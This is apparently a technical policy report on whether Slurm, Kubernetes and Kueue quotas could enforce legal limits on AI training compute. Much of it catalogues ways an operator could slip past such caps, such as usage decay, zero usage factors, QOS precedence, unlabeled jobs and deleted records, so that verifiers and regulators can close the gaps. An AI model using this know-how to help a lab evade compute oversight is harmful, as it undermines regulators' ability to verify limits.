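# Compute limits enforced by cluster schedulers and cloud control planes

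## Jobs, tenants, operators and what a compute limit counts

A compute limit is a rule on how much computation somebody may use. It can cap the number of chips a company runs at one time, or the total work those chips do over weeks and months. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of GPUs (processors first made for graphics, now the standard chip for AI) running together for months. Compute limits interest people who work on AI policy because an authority can find and count hardware on that scale more easily than data or ideas. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the thresholds governments have written so far rely on developers' self-reported figures.

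Data centers routinely ration computing power for commercial reasons. Their software holds work back until machines are free, refuses requests that exceed a customer's agreed amount, and logs who used what for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the companies which supply computing power use this position to help regulators by keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and, in some cases, cutting off access. Whether the software could enforce a legal limit depends on who controls it and on what it counts.

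### One job, from request to running chips

Suppose a researcher at an AI lab wants to train a language model on 20,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The researcher writes a short script that names the program to run, the number of GPUs, the time limit and the project to charge, then submits it to a cluster's scheduler. A cluster is a set of servers wired together to work on shared jobs, and the scheduler is the software that decides which jobs run, when, and on which machines. Slurm is a common scheduler in research computing, and Kubernetes does similar work in many commercial data centers.

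The scheduler first checks the request against its rules and accepts, holds or refuses the job. This step is called job admission. One of the rules may be a quota, which limits the resources that one user, group or customer may hold. An accepted job waits until enough machines are free. The scheduler then reserves particular servers, and a small agent program on each one starts the researcher's code. The scheduler's records now show an allocation, with the number of GPUs, the project and the start time. The usual unit of these records is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU allocated for one hour, even if it sits idle while someone debugs the code.

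The control plane is the set of systems that issue commands to create, start, stop and connect machines, as distinct from the machines that do customers' work. In a cloud data center, it takes a request for machines, checks the customer's identity and quota, picks physical hardware, starts it and connects it to a network. Some clusters request machines from the control plane whenever a large job arrives, while in others staff set up the machines months in advance and the job runs without using the control plane. A control-plane quota therefore limits how many machines a customer can hold, but any number of jobs can then run on those machines without another check by the control plane.

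NVIDIA's DGX H100 server holds eight GPUs, so the researcher's job occupies 2,500 servers. A server may run a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, or the provider may give a customer the whole machine without a hypervisor, which the industry calls bare metal. The facility houses the servers and supplies power, cooling and outside network links. Each H100 in this server draws up to 700 watts, so the job's GPUs alone can draw up to 14 megawatts. The building's electricity meters measure that load but do not record jobs or projects.

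### Who holds the controls

The researcher is a user, a person who submits jobs. A provider is a company that leases out computing hardware, and a tenant is a customer whose work runs on that hardware, isolated from other customers' work. The operator is whoever has administrator control over the cluster's scheduler and control plane, and so can change a quota or switch off a check. The verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator or treaty inspector, who wants to know whether someone complied with a limit.

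Heim and colleagues use fewer parties: customers, compute providers and regulators. They define providers as the entities that own and operate data centers, which is a fair description of most cloud business. With large AI clusters, though, one company may own the hardware and another operate it. A legal duty on "the provider" may then fall on a company that no longer runs the software in question. The three arrangements below show how this can happen.

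When a lab owns its cluster, its staff install the scheduler, write the quotas and submit the jobs, so the lab is the operator and there is no tenant. Heim and colleagues still count such a lab as a compute provider, even though it leases nothing to anyone, so that a company cannot escape its duties by calling its usage internal.

A lab may instead rent managed machines. The provider is then the operator and runs both the control plane and the scheduler, while the lab is a tenant with a user's rights. Some labs rent virtual machines and install their own scheduler on them. In that case the provider controls how many machines exist and the lab controls what runs on them, so each can enforce limits only on the part it controls.

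A lab may also lease a whole building of bare servers. The provider keeps the property, the power feed and the contract, while the lab installs the operating systems, the scheduler and the tools that start and stop machines. The lab is formally a tenant, as in the managed case, but it is also the operator. For a limit enforced in software, its position is therefore much closer to that of a lab that owns its cluster.

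### Converting operations into GPU-hours

Schedulers count GPU-hours, and rules on AI training mostly count FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The conversion is a product of four numbers:

FLOP = GPUs × seconds × peak rate × utilization

The peak rate is the number of operations per second the chip could perform in theory. Utilization is the average share of that peak which the run achieves, a stricter measure than the share of time the chip was busy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain to developers how the EU's AI Act applies to them. An annex gives the same formula with a worked example, in which 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, at a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second (989 × 10^12) and 50 percent utilization, come to about 6.5 ×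 10^23 FLOP.

Now take a limit of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and assume 40 percent utilization:

- 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per GPU per second
- 10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 2.53 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or about 7.0 × 10^7 GPU-hours
- spread over 20,000 GPUs, about 3,510 hours, or 146 days

Utilization is the weak term in converting GPU-hours to FLOP, because it depends on the particular run and the engineers' skill, and a scheduler's allocation records do not contain it. In language-model training it is usually between 20 and 60 percent. If an authority sets the limit at 7.0 × 10^7 GPU-hours and the lab then improves its code, the lab can pass 10^26 FLOP without exceeding its hours. A cap meant to hold at any utilization has to assume the peak rate, which lowers it to about 2.8 × 10^7 GPU-hours. No real training run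 sustains the peak, so under this cap a lab runs out of hours before it reaches 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, it runs out after 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The number of GPU-hours also depends on numerical precision. The 989 teraFLOP rate is for BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. The H100 can also compute in FP8, which uses 8 bits per number, and NVIDIA (2022) states that this doubles throughput. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so 10^26 operations in FP8 count the same as 10^26 in BF16 but take half the GPU-hours.

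| Arithmetic on H100s | Utilization | GPU-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Days on 20,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 989 teraFLOP/s | 40% | 7.0 × 10^7 | 146 |
| BF16, 989 teraFLOP/s | 100% | 2.8 × 10^7 | 59 |
| FP8, 1,979 teraFLOP/s | 40% | 3.5 × 10^7 | 73 |
| FP8, 1,979 teraFLOP/s | 100% | 1.4 × 10^7 | 29 |

If the cap has to hold for either format at any utilization, it must be the one in the last row. A lab that trains in BF16 at 40 percent utilization then reaches the cap after 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of what the rule nominally allows.

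NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP per second for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, these rates are with sparsity and are half as high without it. With sparsity, the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a fixed pattern, so the doubled figures count operations that it never carries out. The calculations here use the lower, "dense" figures. A rule that used the higher figures to convert a FLOP limit into GPU-hours would permit half as many GPU-hours as intended.

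An accurate tally of GPU-hours does not show which hours count as training compute. Under the Commission's guidance, if a developer generates 100 samples of non-public synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the computation behind all 100 counts. Model evaluations need not count, and neither do exploratory experiments done only to inform staff. A scheduler's log lists all of these as GPU jobs, with names chosen by users. The cluster's total will overstate training compute until someone sorts the jobs, and errors in sorting can also understate it. For some large language models, the Commission accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and then by roughly six. Cluster software can run jobs without either figure and normally does not record them. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent with either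 method.

### Limits at one time and limits in total

Software can enforce a cap on GPUs held at one time using only the current state of the cluster, without considering past usage. When a job arrives, the software adds the GPUs the job requests to those already allocated and compares the sum with the cap. When a job ends, its GPUs stop counting toward the cap.

A cap on total compute use needs a running total that survives restarts, follows a project across account names and adds up use across all the lab's clusters. The total must never reset, because a cap that resets every month limits only the rate of use. Someone also has to decide whether the software kills a job that reaches the cap partway through, or lets it finish and refuses the next one.

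A cap on simultaneous GPUs can't replace a cap on total GPU-hours, or vice versa. At 40 percent utilization in BF16, a lab that never holds more than 1,000 H100s still reaches 10^26 FLOP after about eight years. A lab with a total budget of 7.0 × 10^7 GPU-hours can spend it on 100,000 GPUs in 29 days, which may be far too fast for a verifier who hoped to check partway through. But a cap on simultaneous GPUs with an end date does bound the total, without requiring a ledger of GPU-hours. A thousand H100s running for one year cannot exceed about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even in FP8 at full peak.

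US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, used both forms in its reporting rules, as Ansari describes, with one threshold for the total computation in a training run and another for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast networking. The second threshold is a limit on capacity, so converting it to a number of chips doesn't involve duration or utilization. The threshold is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at the BF16 rate, or half that number at the FP8 rate.

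### The reference monitor as a test

Computer security researchers asked long before AI whether software can enforce a limit on someone determined to exceed it. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it feared what *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) called the malicious user, a person with a legitimate login who writes programs to get around the controls. Anderson's panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. A reference monitor has to meet three conditions, which apply to compute limits with little change.

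- The check is always invoked. If some programs may skip it, Anderson reasoned, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two conditions themselves. For a compute limit, this means that no GPU does work which the limiting software has not admitted.
- The mechanism is tamper-proof. For a compute limit, the party under the limit must be unable to change the ceiling, the software that applies it or, where the limit is on total use, the ledger.
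- The mechanism is small enough for analysis and tests to cover completely. Without that, nobody has grounds for certifying that the first two conditions hold. In the case of a legal limit, "nobody" includes a verifier who may have little access to the machines.

Anderson applied the conditions to a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole was also a poor candidate for the checking mechanism, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. Modern schedulers and control planes are large programs too, so treating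 one as the checking mechanism is open to the same objection.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, adds that the mechanism loses its integrity if anyone can alter it by program or by hand, and that it must apply to the operating system as well as to users' programs. According to the first volume, the concept assumes that the system has reliably identified every user and that physical security and sound procedures already protect the machine. The Air Force could provide these safeguards because it ran the computers and the threat came from their users. A lab that operates its own cluster also provides them, but it is the party that the limit is supposed to bind.

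## Slurm job admission and GPU-time budgets

Slurm is an open-source scheduler that began on government supercomputers and has spread to AI companies. NVIDIA says that more than half of the top 100 systems in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking use it. Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use it for some tasks, including parts of AI training, according to *Nvidia SchedMD Buy* (2026), a Reuters report published in Deccan Herald. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company uses another method, based on Google technology.

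An administrator can set a cap on total GPU time in Slurm with one command. Under default settings the cap has no effect, because Slurm does not enforce limits, does not count GPUs and steadily reduces its recorded total of past use. An administrator can change all three settings, but the cap alone doesn't show whether anyone has.

### The path of a job

Slurm has four main parts:

- slurmctld, the controller, keeps the queue and decides which jobs start on which machines.
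- slurmd runs on every compute server, where it starts a job's processes and tracks them.
- slurmdbd passes information between the controller and the accounting database.
- The accounting database, which runs on MySQL or MariaDB, holds the users, their limits and the records of past jobs.

SchedMD (2012), which develops Slurm, recommends that only slurmdbd be able to read and write the database. When an administrator changes a limit, slurmdbd sends the change to the controller, which keeps its own copy of the limits and continues to use it if slurmdbd stops responding. The parts of Slurm normally identify users and each other through MUNGE, a separate program that issues credentials based on a secret key shared by the cluster's machines.

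Suppose the researcher from the earlier example asks for 20,000 H100s for 30 days. If the site has installed a submit plugin, the controller first passes the request to it. The plugin is a short program, often written in Lua, that can reject or change the request. The controller then checks whether the researcher may charge the job to the project named in the script, and whether the job may use the requested quality of service (QOS). A QOS is a named set of limits and privileges, such as "urgent" or "low priority", that administrators attach to jobs.

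The controller next compares the request with the limits that apply. It refuses some requests, for instance when a user already has too many jobs in the system. More often it accepts the job and holds it in the queue with a code that gives the reason. Administrators can turn most of these holds into refusals by setting a flag on a QOS.

Slurm mostly starts queued jobs in order of priority. By default, it can base priority on a job's size, its time in the queue and its owners' recent usage. Every 30 seconds, a procedure called backfill looks for smaller jobs that can use idle machines without delaying the large ones. Before a job starts, the controller can run a script called a prolog, and slurmd can run another on each server. If a prolog fails, the job normally goes back to the queue. Administrators decide what the controller's prolog does, so they could use it for an additional check on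 large jobs. Once the job is running, its GPU time counts toward the limits, and the controller sends a record of the job to slurmdbd.

Slurm counts only the jobs it starts. If a site lets people log in to a compute server directly, they can launch programs there outside any job. Administrators can block such logins or use an add-on that places the programs inside an existing job's allocation.

### Associations and the order of limits

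Slurm attaches most limits to an association, a database entry identified by cluster, account, user and, optionally, partition. An account here is a project or department under which Slurm records a job's time, and a partition is a named group of servers with its own rules. One association might combine the cluster "east", the account "pretraining", the user "mira" and the partition "h100". Accounts can contain other accounts, and a group limit on an account covers everyone below it.

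The cluster is part of an association's key, so a cap on an association covers only one cluster. If a lab has two clusters and gives the pretraining account the full budget on each, the account can use twice the budget. slurmdbd can collect records from several clusters in one database, so total use is easy to add up afterwards, but the lab still has to divide the cap between the clusters beforehand.

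Administrators can define the same limit in several places. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* gives the order in which Slurm looks for it:

1. the QOS attached to the partition
2. the QOS of the job
3. the user's association
4. the account's association, then those of the accounts above it
5. the cluster's association
6. the partition's own settings

When a limit is set in more than one place, Slurm generally uses the first value it finds, even if a later one is stricter. In SchedMD's example, the partition's QOS allows 20 running jobs and the user's association allows 4, so the user may run 20. A flag on the job's QOS can make Slurm check that QOS before the partition's.

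Group limits, whose names begin with "Grp", are partly an exception. If the account has a stricter group limit than the user, Slurm enforces the account's. A cap on the pretraining account therefore holds even if an administrator gives one of its users a larger budget. However, SchedMD describes this exception only for accounts and users. By the listed order, a QOS with a larger budget would still take precedence over the account's cap, so an administrator could loosen the cap by creating such a QOS, without changing the account's entry.

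### Setting a cap of 10^26 FLOP

The limit for a cumulative cap is GrpTRESMins. TRES stands for "trackable resources", Slurm's term for anything it can count, such as processors, memory or GPUs. GrpTRESMins is the total number of resource-minutes that all past, present and future jobs in a group may use. The budget for 10^26 FLOP, at 40 percent utilization in BF16, was about 7.0 × 10^7 GPU-hours, or 4.2 × 10^9 GPU-minutes. An administrator can set it on the pretraining account like this:

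`sacctmgr modify account pretraining set GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=4213000000`

The command stores the limit, but three other settings determine whether Slurm enforces it. The most important is AccountingStorageEnforce, which is empty by default. Slurm does not enforce the limits in the database unless this setting includes "limits" or an option that implies it, according to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*.

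The cap also requires Slurm to track GPUs. By default, Slurm tracks processors, memory, energy and several other resources, but not GPUs, according to Ubuntu Linux's Slurm configuration manual. An administrator has to add "gres/gpu" to the list of tracked resources. The cap also works only with the default priority method, "multifactor", so a site that switches to plain first-in, first-out order loses the cap.

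With these settings, the cap can work in two ways. Suppose the lab trains its model in a series of 30-day jobs on 20,000 GPUs and, for now, that the tally of past use is accurate. Each job uses 8.64 × 10^8 GPU-minutes, so after four jobs the budget has enough left for about 26 more days. Under the ordinary "limits" option, Slurm starts the fifth job anyway, because the account has not reached its cap. It kills the job when the budget runs out, and the lab loses any work since the last checkpoint.

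The "safe" option avoids that loss. Slurm then starts a job only if the remaining budget covers the job's full requested time, so no job reaches the cap partway through. The fifth job would wait in the queue until the lab shortened its request to 26 days or an administrator raised the cap. This option is better for a lab that wants to stay within a budget.

Slurm can also cap the GPU-minutes of each job. This would not limit the total GPU-time of a training run, since a lab can save the run's progress at the end of one job and continue in the next.

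### Why the default cap never binds

Slurm gradually reduces the past use it counts toward GrpTRESMins. It uses the same record to set priorities, so that people who have used the cluster heavily in recent weeks wait longer for their next job, and use from last year should matter little for that purpose. The setting PriorityDecayHalfLife determines how fast old use decays. Its default is seven days, according to SchedMD, so a GPU-minute counts as half a minute after one week and a quarter after two. Slurm recalculates the tally every five minutes.

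This puts a ceiling on the tally. Let r be the number of GPUs in constant use and H the half-life in minutes. Each minute adds r GPU-minutes to the tally, and decay removes a fraction of it equal to ln 2 ÷ H, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The tally stops growing when the two amounts are equal:

tally × (ln 2 ÷ H) = r

highest tally = r × H ÷ ln 2

For 20,000 GPUs and a half-life H of 10,080 minutes, the tally never exceeds about 2.9 × 10^8 GPU-minutes, however long the GPUs run. This equals about ten days of use of all 20,000 GPUs. After the GPUs have run for a time t, the tally is this maximum multiplied by 1 − 2^(−t/H).

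| Days on 20,000 GPUs | GPU-minutes used | GPU-minutes in the tally | Tally as a share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.0 × 10^8 | 1.5 × 10^8 | 3.5% |
| 28 | 8.1 × 10^8 | 2.7 × 10^8 | 6.5% |
| 56 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 2.9 × 10^8 | 6.9% |
| 146 | 4.2 × 10^9 | 2.9 × 10^8 | 6.9% |
| 365 | 1.05 × 10^10 | 2.9 × 10^8 | 6.9% |

After 146 days the lab has used its whole budget, but Slurm's tally shows only 7 percent of it as used. After a year the lab has performed about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Slurm is still admitting its jobs. The "safe" option makes almost no difference, because a new 30-day job needs 8.64 × 10^8 GPU-minutes, which fits easily in the budget that appears to remain. Only a single job with a requested run time of more than about 136 days would have to wait.

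When Slurm decays past usage, a cap on total use becomes a loose cap on the rate of use. With a seven-day half-life, a lab would have to keep about 290,000 GPUs running to reach a tally of 4.2 × 10^9 GPU-minutes. A lab running 300,000 GPUs would reach the cap only after 34 days, having used three and a half times its budget.

A longer half-life helps only partly. For 20,000 GPUs, the cap has no effect unless the half-life exceeds about 101 days. Even with a half-life of one year, Slurm stops the lab after 171 days instead of 146, a 17 percent overrun.

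Administrators can switch decay off for the whole cluster by setting the half-life to zero, which, according to the manual, keeps past use at full weight indefinitely. In SchedMD's *What is "current_period" in fairshare calculation?* (2021), a support request, an administrator wrote that his site had chosen zero for the opposite reason, to give past use less weight. The manual also tells sites that choose zero to set a date on which Slurm clears the tally, and the longest interval it offers is a year. A lab could then use one full budget before 1 January and another after it, reaching 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 292 uninterrupted days. Turning decay off also changes the priorities of everyone else on the cluster, and SchedMD advises most sites to leave decay on so that machines don't sit idle.

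The better remedy is the NoDecay flag, which stops the decay of GrpTRESMins for one QOS. Accounts have no such flag, so the administrator has to put the cap on a QOS. Jobs under a different QOS would then escape the cap unless the administrator attaches the capped QOS to every partition that contains GPUs. SchedMD notes that partitions with the same QOS share one limit, as a total cap requires. The administrator also has to make sure that no job can use a QOS flagged to override the partition's limits. By default Slurm never clears past use, so the tally keeps growing for as long as the QOS and its record last.

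None of this affects GrpTRES, Slurm's cap on the number of GPUs in use at one time, because that cap does not depend on a record of past use that could decay. An authority that had to rely on Slurm could reasonably prefer this kind of cap, with an end date, because it would have fewer settings to check.

### Other ways around the cap

Decay is the largest of several gaps in SchedMD's documentation. Some of the others depend on an administrator's choices, and any user can exploit at least one.

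**Lowering a cap during a run.** Suppose a regulator orders a lab to reduce its budget while a large job is running. Under the "safe" option, Slurm lets the job run until its requested time ends, which may be weeks away, even if the account is now over its limit. Without "safe", the outcome is less clear, because SchedMD states both that lowering a limit does not cancel running jobs and that Slurm kills a group's jobs when the group reaches its GrpTRESMins. A regulator would want to test which happens before relying on it.

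Deleting an association immediately cancels all of its running and waiting jobs. SchedMD warns that the controller then loses the usage recorded for that user or account. If an administrator later restored the association, its tally would presumably start again from zero. The old job records may still be in the database, so the lost total could be recovered, but the controller would not apply it automatically.

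**Requests that don't name a GPU type.** In a cluster with several types of GPU, an administrator may want to limit only the most powerful, and Slurm accepts a limit on a single type, such as the H100. But if a user requests eight GPUs without naming a type, Slurm does not apply the H100 limit, even when it assigns eight H100s. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and publishes a short submit plugin that rejects GPU requests that don't name a type. Administrators can instead cap GPUs of all types together, but then an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one.

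The same problem can affect the records. If a site tracks only specific GPU types, Slurm may book a general request under the wrong type, according to the manual distributed by Ubuntu. Anyone converting those GPU-hours into FLOP would use the wrong peak rate. Sites can avoid undercounting by tracking GPUs in general as well as each type.

Slurm multiplies the time a job uses by the UsageFactor of its QOS. This has ordinary uses, such as counting urgent jobs double or night jobs at half. If the factor is zero, the job adds no timed use to the tally, so a lab could run its whole training job under such a QOS without using any of its GPU-minute budget. A similar setting, LimitFactor, multiplies an association's limits on resources held at one time, so a factor of 2 raises a cap of 1,000 GPUs to 2,000.

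These factors change the tally, so a verifier who reads only the tally would miss the jobs. The verifier could recalculate usage without the factors from the separate job records, which give each job's GPU count and start and end times.

**Missing records.** Slurm's "nojobs" option lets a site enforce limits without storing any information about individual jobs. SchedMD offers it to sites that want limits but don't care about utilization figures. Sites can also delete old records automatically, for example after 12 months, with or without an archive copy. And if slurmdbd is unavailable for long enough, the controller runs out of room for waiting records and begins to drop them. Each of these has an innocent use or cause, but each can leave a verifier who arrives a year after a training run with no record of it.

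In Slurm, a coordinator manages a particular account, while an Administrator can change any limit and alter anything in the controller. In 2025, SchedMD fixed a flaw in the accounting system that let a coordinator promote a user to Administrator (Wickberg, 2025). Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, at 4.2 out of 10. The flaw is more serious than its score implies for compute limits, because an Administrator can remove them. Ubuntu has fixed it in two long-term versions, but support for another affected version ended before it received a fix.

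Ordinary bugs can also weaken limits. Slurm 25.11.5 made the controller recheck limits when someone changes an existing job's QOS, association or partition, according to the change list in *github SchedMD/slurm slurm-25-11-5-1*. The entry implies that such a change could previously let a job past a limit that would have stopped it at submission. The same update fixed a fault that corrupted associations and another that put extra records in the database. Anderson's third condition was that the checking mechanism be small enough to verify completely. Slurm does not meet this condition, because a correct result depends on the controller, the database, MUNGE, the submit plugin and dozens of settings.

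The settings also vary widely between sites. *Job scheduling on high-performance computing systems* (Poldrack, 2026) cautions ordinary users that advice for one Slurm installation may not work on another. A verifier would also need each cluster's configuration, including its plugins and every QOS, to interpret the cap in the database.

### NVIDIA's purchase and the open-source code

In December 2025 NVIDIA bought SchedMD, which two of Slurm's developers had founded in 2010. SchedMD had about 40 employees, according to TechInformed's *Nvidia acquires workload scheduler SchedMD while expanding open source models*, and NVIDIA did not disclose the price. The leading maker of AI chips now employs the main developers of the software that many of its customers use to allocate those chips. NVIDIA promised to keep Slurm open-source and "vendor-neutral", meaning that Slurm would keep working with other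 companies' chips.

Most of the objections concern competition. Five people in the AI and supercomputer industries told Reuters, in the report carried by Deccan Herald, of fears that NVIDIA would favor its own chips, for example by supporting them in Slurm sooner than those of its rival AMD. Other Slurm users were not immediately worried but were watching NVIDIA. In an April 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the US Departments of Energy and Defense how far their supercomputers depend on Slurm and whether their contracts require it to remain open-source. Her letter describes Slurm as a formerly free product that has become proprietary, which is an overstatement because NVIDIA still gives the code away. She makes a stronger, narrower point that the promise to keep distributing Slurm does not guarantee that every future feature will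 be open-source.

Even if a government asked NVIDIA, after the purchase, to build a compute cap into Slurm, the software's license would make it impractical to stop customers from removing the cap. The Stack's *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm, snaffles SchedMD* reports that Slurm is available under the GPL, which lets anyone change the code and run the changed version. NVIDIA's product page, *Slurm*, presents this freedom to customize the software as an advantage. An operator who did not want the cap could delete it from the code or keep using an older version that never had it.

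NVIDIA has some influence over what operators run. It sells support, and its engineers now prepare new versions of Slurm. McMullan (2026) of NVIDIA announced version 26.05.3 in August. A lab that stayed on an old version would have to go without later fixes and support for new chips, or write its own. That would be hard for a small company. Large users could manage it more easily, and an engineer quoted in The Stack expected some of them to be ready to fork Slurm if NVIDIA changed the terms.

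Because Slurm's code is open, a verifier can read exactly how it adds up GPU-minutes, applies the half-life and decides whether to start a job, and can test a proposed cap on a small cluster before a government adopts it. But the verifier can't tell from the published code whether a particular lab is running that version or one its own engineers have changed.

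## Kubernetes admission control and GPU quotas

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running programs across many servers. Its built-in quota refuses any request that would take a team over its allowance, but it counts only the GPUs the team holds at one moment. Kubernetes has no equivalent of Slurm's cumulative budgets, which limit total use over time. Its quota also doesn't count programs that someone starts on a server without going through Kubernetes.

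### From request to running program

The unit of work in Kubernetes is the pod, a set of one or more containers that run together on one server. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs. The researcher's training job on 20,000 H100s would take 2,500 pods with eight GPUs each.

The researcher describes the job in a file and sends it to the API server, the program through which people and other parts of Kubernetes read and change the state of the cluster. A background program called a controller then asks the API server to create the pods, one request per pod. Each request goes through these steps:

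1. **Authentication.** The API server works out who is calling, for example from a certificate or a token. It treats callers without credentials as anonymous.
2. **Authorization.** It checks whether the caller may create pods in this namespace, a named division of the cluster that often belongs to one team.
3. **Mutating admission.** Plugins can change the request, for instance by filling in settings that the user left out.
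4. **Validating admission.** Plugins can refuse the request but not change it. The ResourceQuota plugin adds the requested GPUs to those the namespace already holds and compares the sum with the limit.
5. **Storage.** The API server writes the pod to the cluster's database, etcd.
6. **Scheduling.** The scheduler finds a server with enough free GPUs and assigns the pod to it.
7. **Starting the container.** The kubelet, an agent program on that server, obtains the GPUs and starts the pod's containers.

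Kubernetes checks the GPU quota only in the fourth step. The scheduler checks for free capacity but not the quota, and nothing checks the quota again once the pod is running. A pod that passes the quota check can wait days for a free server, and the GPUs it requested count toward the quota while it waits.

According to the Kubernetes documentation on API access, a request needs approval from only one authorization module, but any admission plugin can reject it. Other plugins therefore can't overrule a rejection by ResourceQuota. This is safer than Slurm's order of limits, in which a looser limit can take precedence over a stricter one.

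ResourceQuota is on by default in Kubernetes 1.36, but an administrator can turn it off with one option when starting the API server, as the project's guide to admission plugins explains.

### What ResourceQuota counts

To cap a namespace at 1,024 GPUs, an administrator creates a ResourceQuota object containing this line:

`requests.nvidia.com/gpu: 1024`

If each pod requests eight GPUs, the API server admits 128 pods and rejects the next with error 403, "Forbidden". Kubernetes' *Policies* describes quotas as covering pods that have not yet succeeded or failed. When a pod finishes, its GPUs no longer count and the team can start another pod. A lab could therefore keep 1,024 H100s busy for a year, which at 40 percent utilization in BF16 gives:

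1,024 GPUs × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

After 286 days the lab would pass 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but its quota usage would still be 1,024 of 1,024 GPUs, the same as on the first day.

A ResourceQuota covers one namespace, and a namespace without one has no limit. To cap the whole cluster, an administrator has to put a quota in every namespace, keep the sum of the quotas below the cap and control who can create namespaces. Kubernetes can also reject pods of a chosen priority in any namespace without a matching quota. These controls apply only within one cluster, because each cluster has its own namespaces and quotas.

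Quotas can also leave a large job only partly started. Suppose the namespace has a quota of 19,000 GPUs and the researcher asks for 20,000. Kubernetes accepts the description of the job, admits 2,375 of its pods and refuses the other 125. If the training program needs all 2,500, the admitted pods may hold 19,000 GPUs without doing useful work. Kubernetes version 1.37, released in August, includes a beta feature called gang scheduling, which starts a group of pods only when the cluster has room for all of them (Kubernetes, 2026). The pods should then wait without holding GPUs, although they would still use up the quota.

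Changing a quota does not affect existing pods. If a regulator ordered the lab to go from 1,024 GPUs to 512, an administrator could change the quota in seconds, but all 128 pods would keep running. Kubernetes would refuse new pods until enough of the old ones had finished. Somebody would have to delete 64 pods to comply with the order immediately.

An administrator could build a cumulative limit on top of the quota. The documentation suggests writing a controller that watches each team's quota use and adjusts the limits. Such a controller could add up GPU-hours, set the quota to zero when the budget ran out and delete the pods still running. It would need its own permanent record of past use, because ResourceQuota doesn't keep one. A verifier would have to check this custom controller as well as Kubernetes.

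### Kueue's queues and borrowing

Kueue, an add-on from the Kubernetes project, provides the queue that ResourceQuota lacks. It keeps a job suspended, with no pods created, until there is enough free quota for the whole job. This avoids the half-started job in the example above.

Administrators set Kueue's limits in a ClusterQueue. Google Cloud's *Implement a Job queuing system with quota sharing between namespaces on GKE* describes a ClusterQueue as governing a pool of resources such as processors, memory and accelerators. The main setting is the nominal quota, the amount of a resource available to the queue at a given time. Each quota applies to a "flavor", which usually stands for a particular group of servers, so a lab can set separate limits for its H100s and its older GPUs.

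ClusterQueues in the same cohort can also share unused quota. Kueue's *Cluster Queue* defines two settings that restrict this sharing. The borrowing limit caps how much quota a queue can borrow from the others, and the lending limit caps how much they can borrow from it.

For example, two teams each have a nominal quota of 1,024 H100s and may borrow up to 512 more. If team B is using 300, team A can hold 1,536, made up of its own 1,024 plus 512 borrowed. If team B is using 800, it has only 224 free to lend, so team A can hold 1,248. Together they can never hold more than 2,048.

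A queue with a nominal quota of 1,024 can therefore exceed it by borrowing. To enforce 1,024 as a hard limit, an authority would have to forbid borrowing or set the limit on the cohort as a whole. Kueue's *Cohort* says that administrators can also give quota to the cohort itself, for its queues to use. A verifier who added up only the queues' quotas would miss that amount.

Kueue's default setup leaves a larger gap because it manages only jobs that carry a label naming a queue. Kubernetes starts an unlabeled job as though Kueue were not installed, and the job's GPUs don't count toward Kueue's quota. An administrator can close the gap by configuring Kueue to manage unlabeled jobs too, or by defining a default queue for the namespace. A ResourceQuota on the same namespace also gives some protection, because the API server checks every pod request against it, whether or not the job has a label.

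Like ResourceQuota, Kueue limits GPUs held at one time and not total use.

### Claims for particular devices

A GPU request in Kubernetes usually specifies only how many GPUs are needed. It doesn't distinguish an H100 from an older NVIDIA chip unless the administrator has given them different names. A newer mechanism, Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), lets users describe the devices they need.

DRA relies on a driver, usually supplied by the device maker, to list the devices on each server and their properties. The administrator defines device classes, such as one for H100s. A user writes a resource claim for a number of devices in a class. The scheduler chooses matching devices and records them in the claim, and the kubelet has the driver prepare them for the pod.

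ResourceQuota can limit how many devices a namespace requests from each device class, so it can cap H100s separately. Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) can also handle ordinary numerical requests, and this support became stable in version 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026). A site can therefore move to DRA gradually, without rewriting its users' jobs.

During such a move, an administrator has to check what each quota counts. If a site has linked a device class to the ordinary GPU name, both quotas count requests made in either form. Without that link, the quota on the ordinary name doesn't count claims. Only the quota on the ordinary name counts GPUs supplied by the older device plugin, which DRA replaces, so a cluster that still runs the plugin on some servers needs that quota to cover every server.

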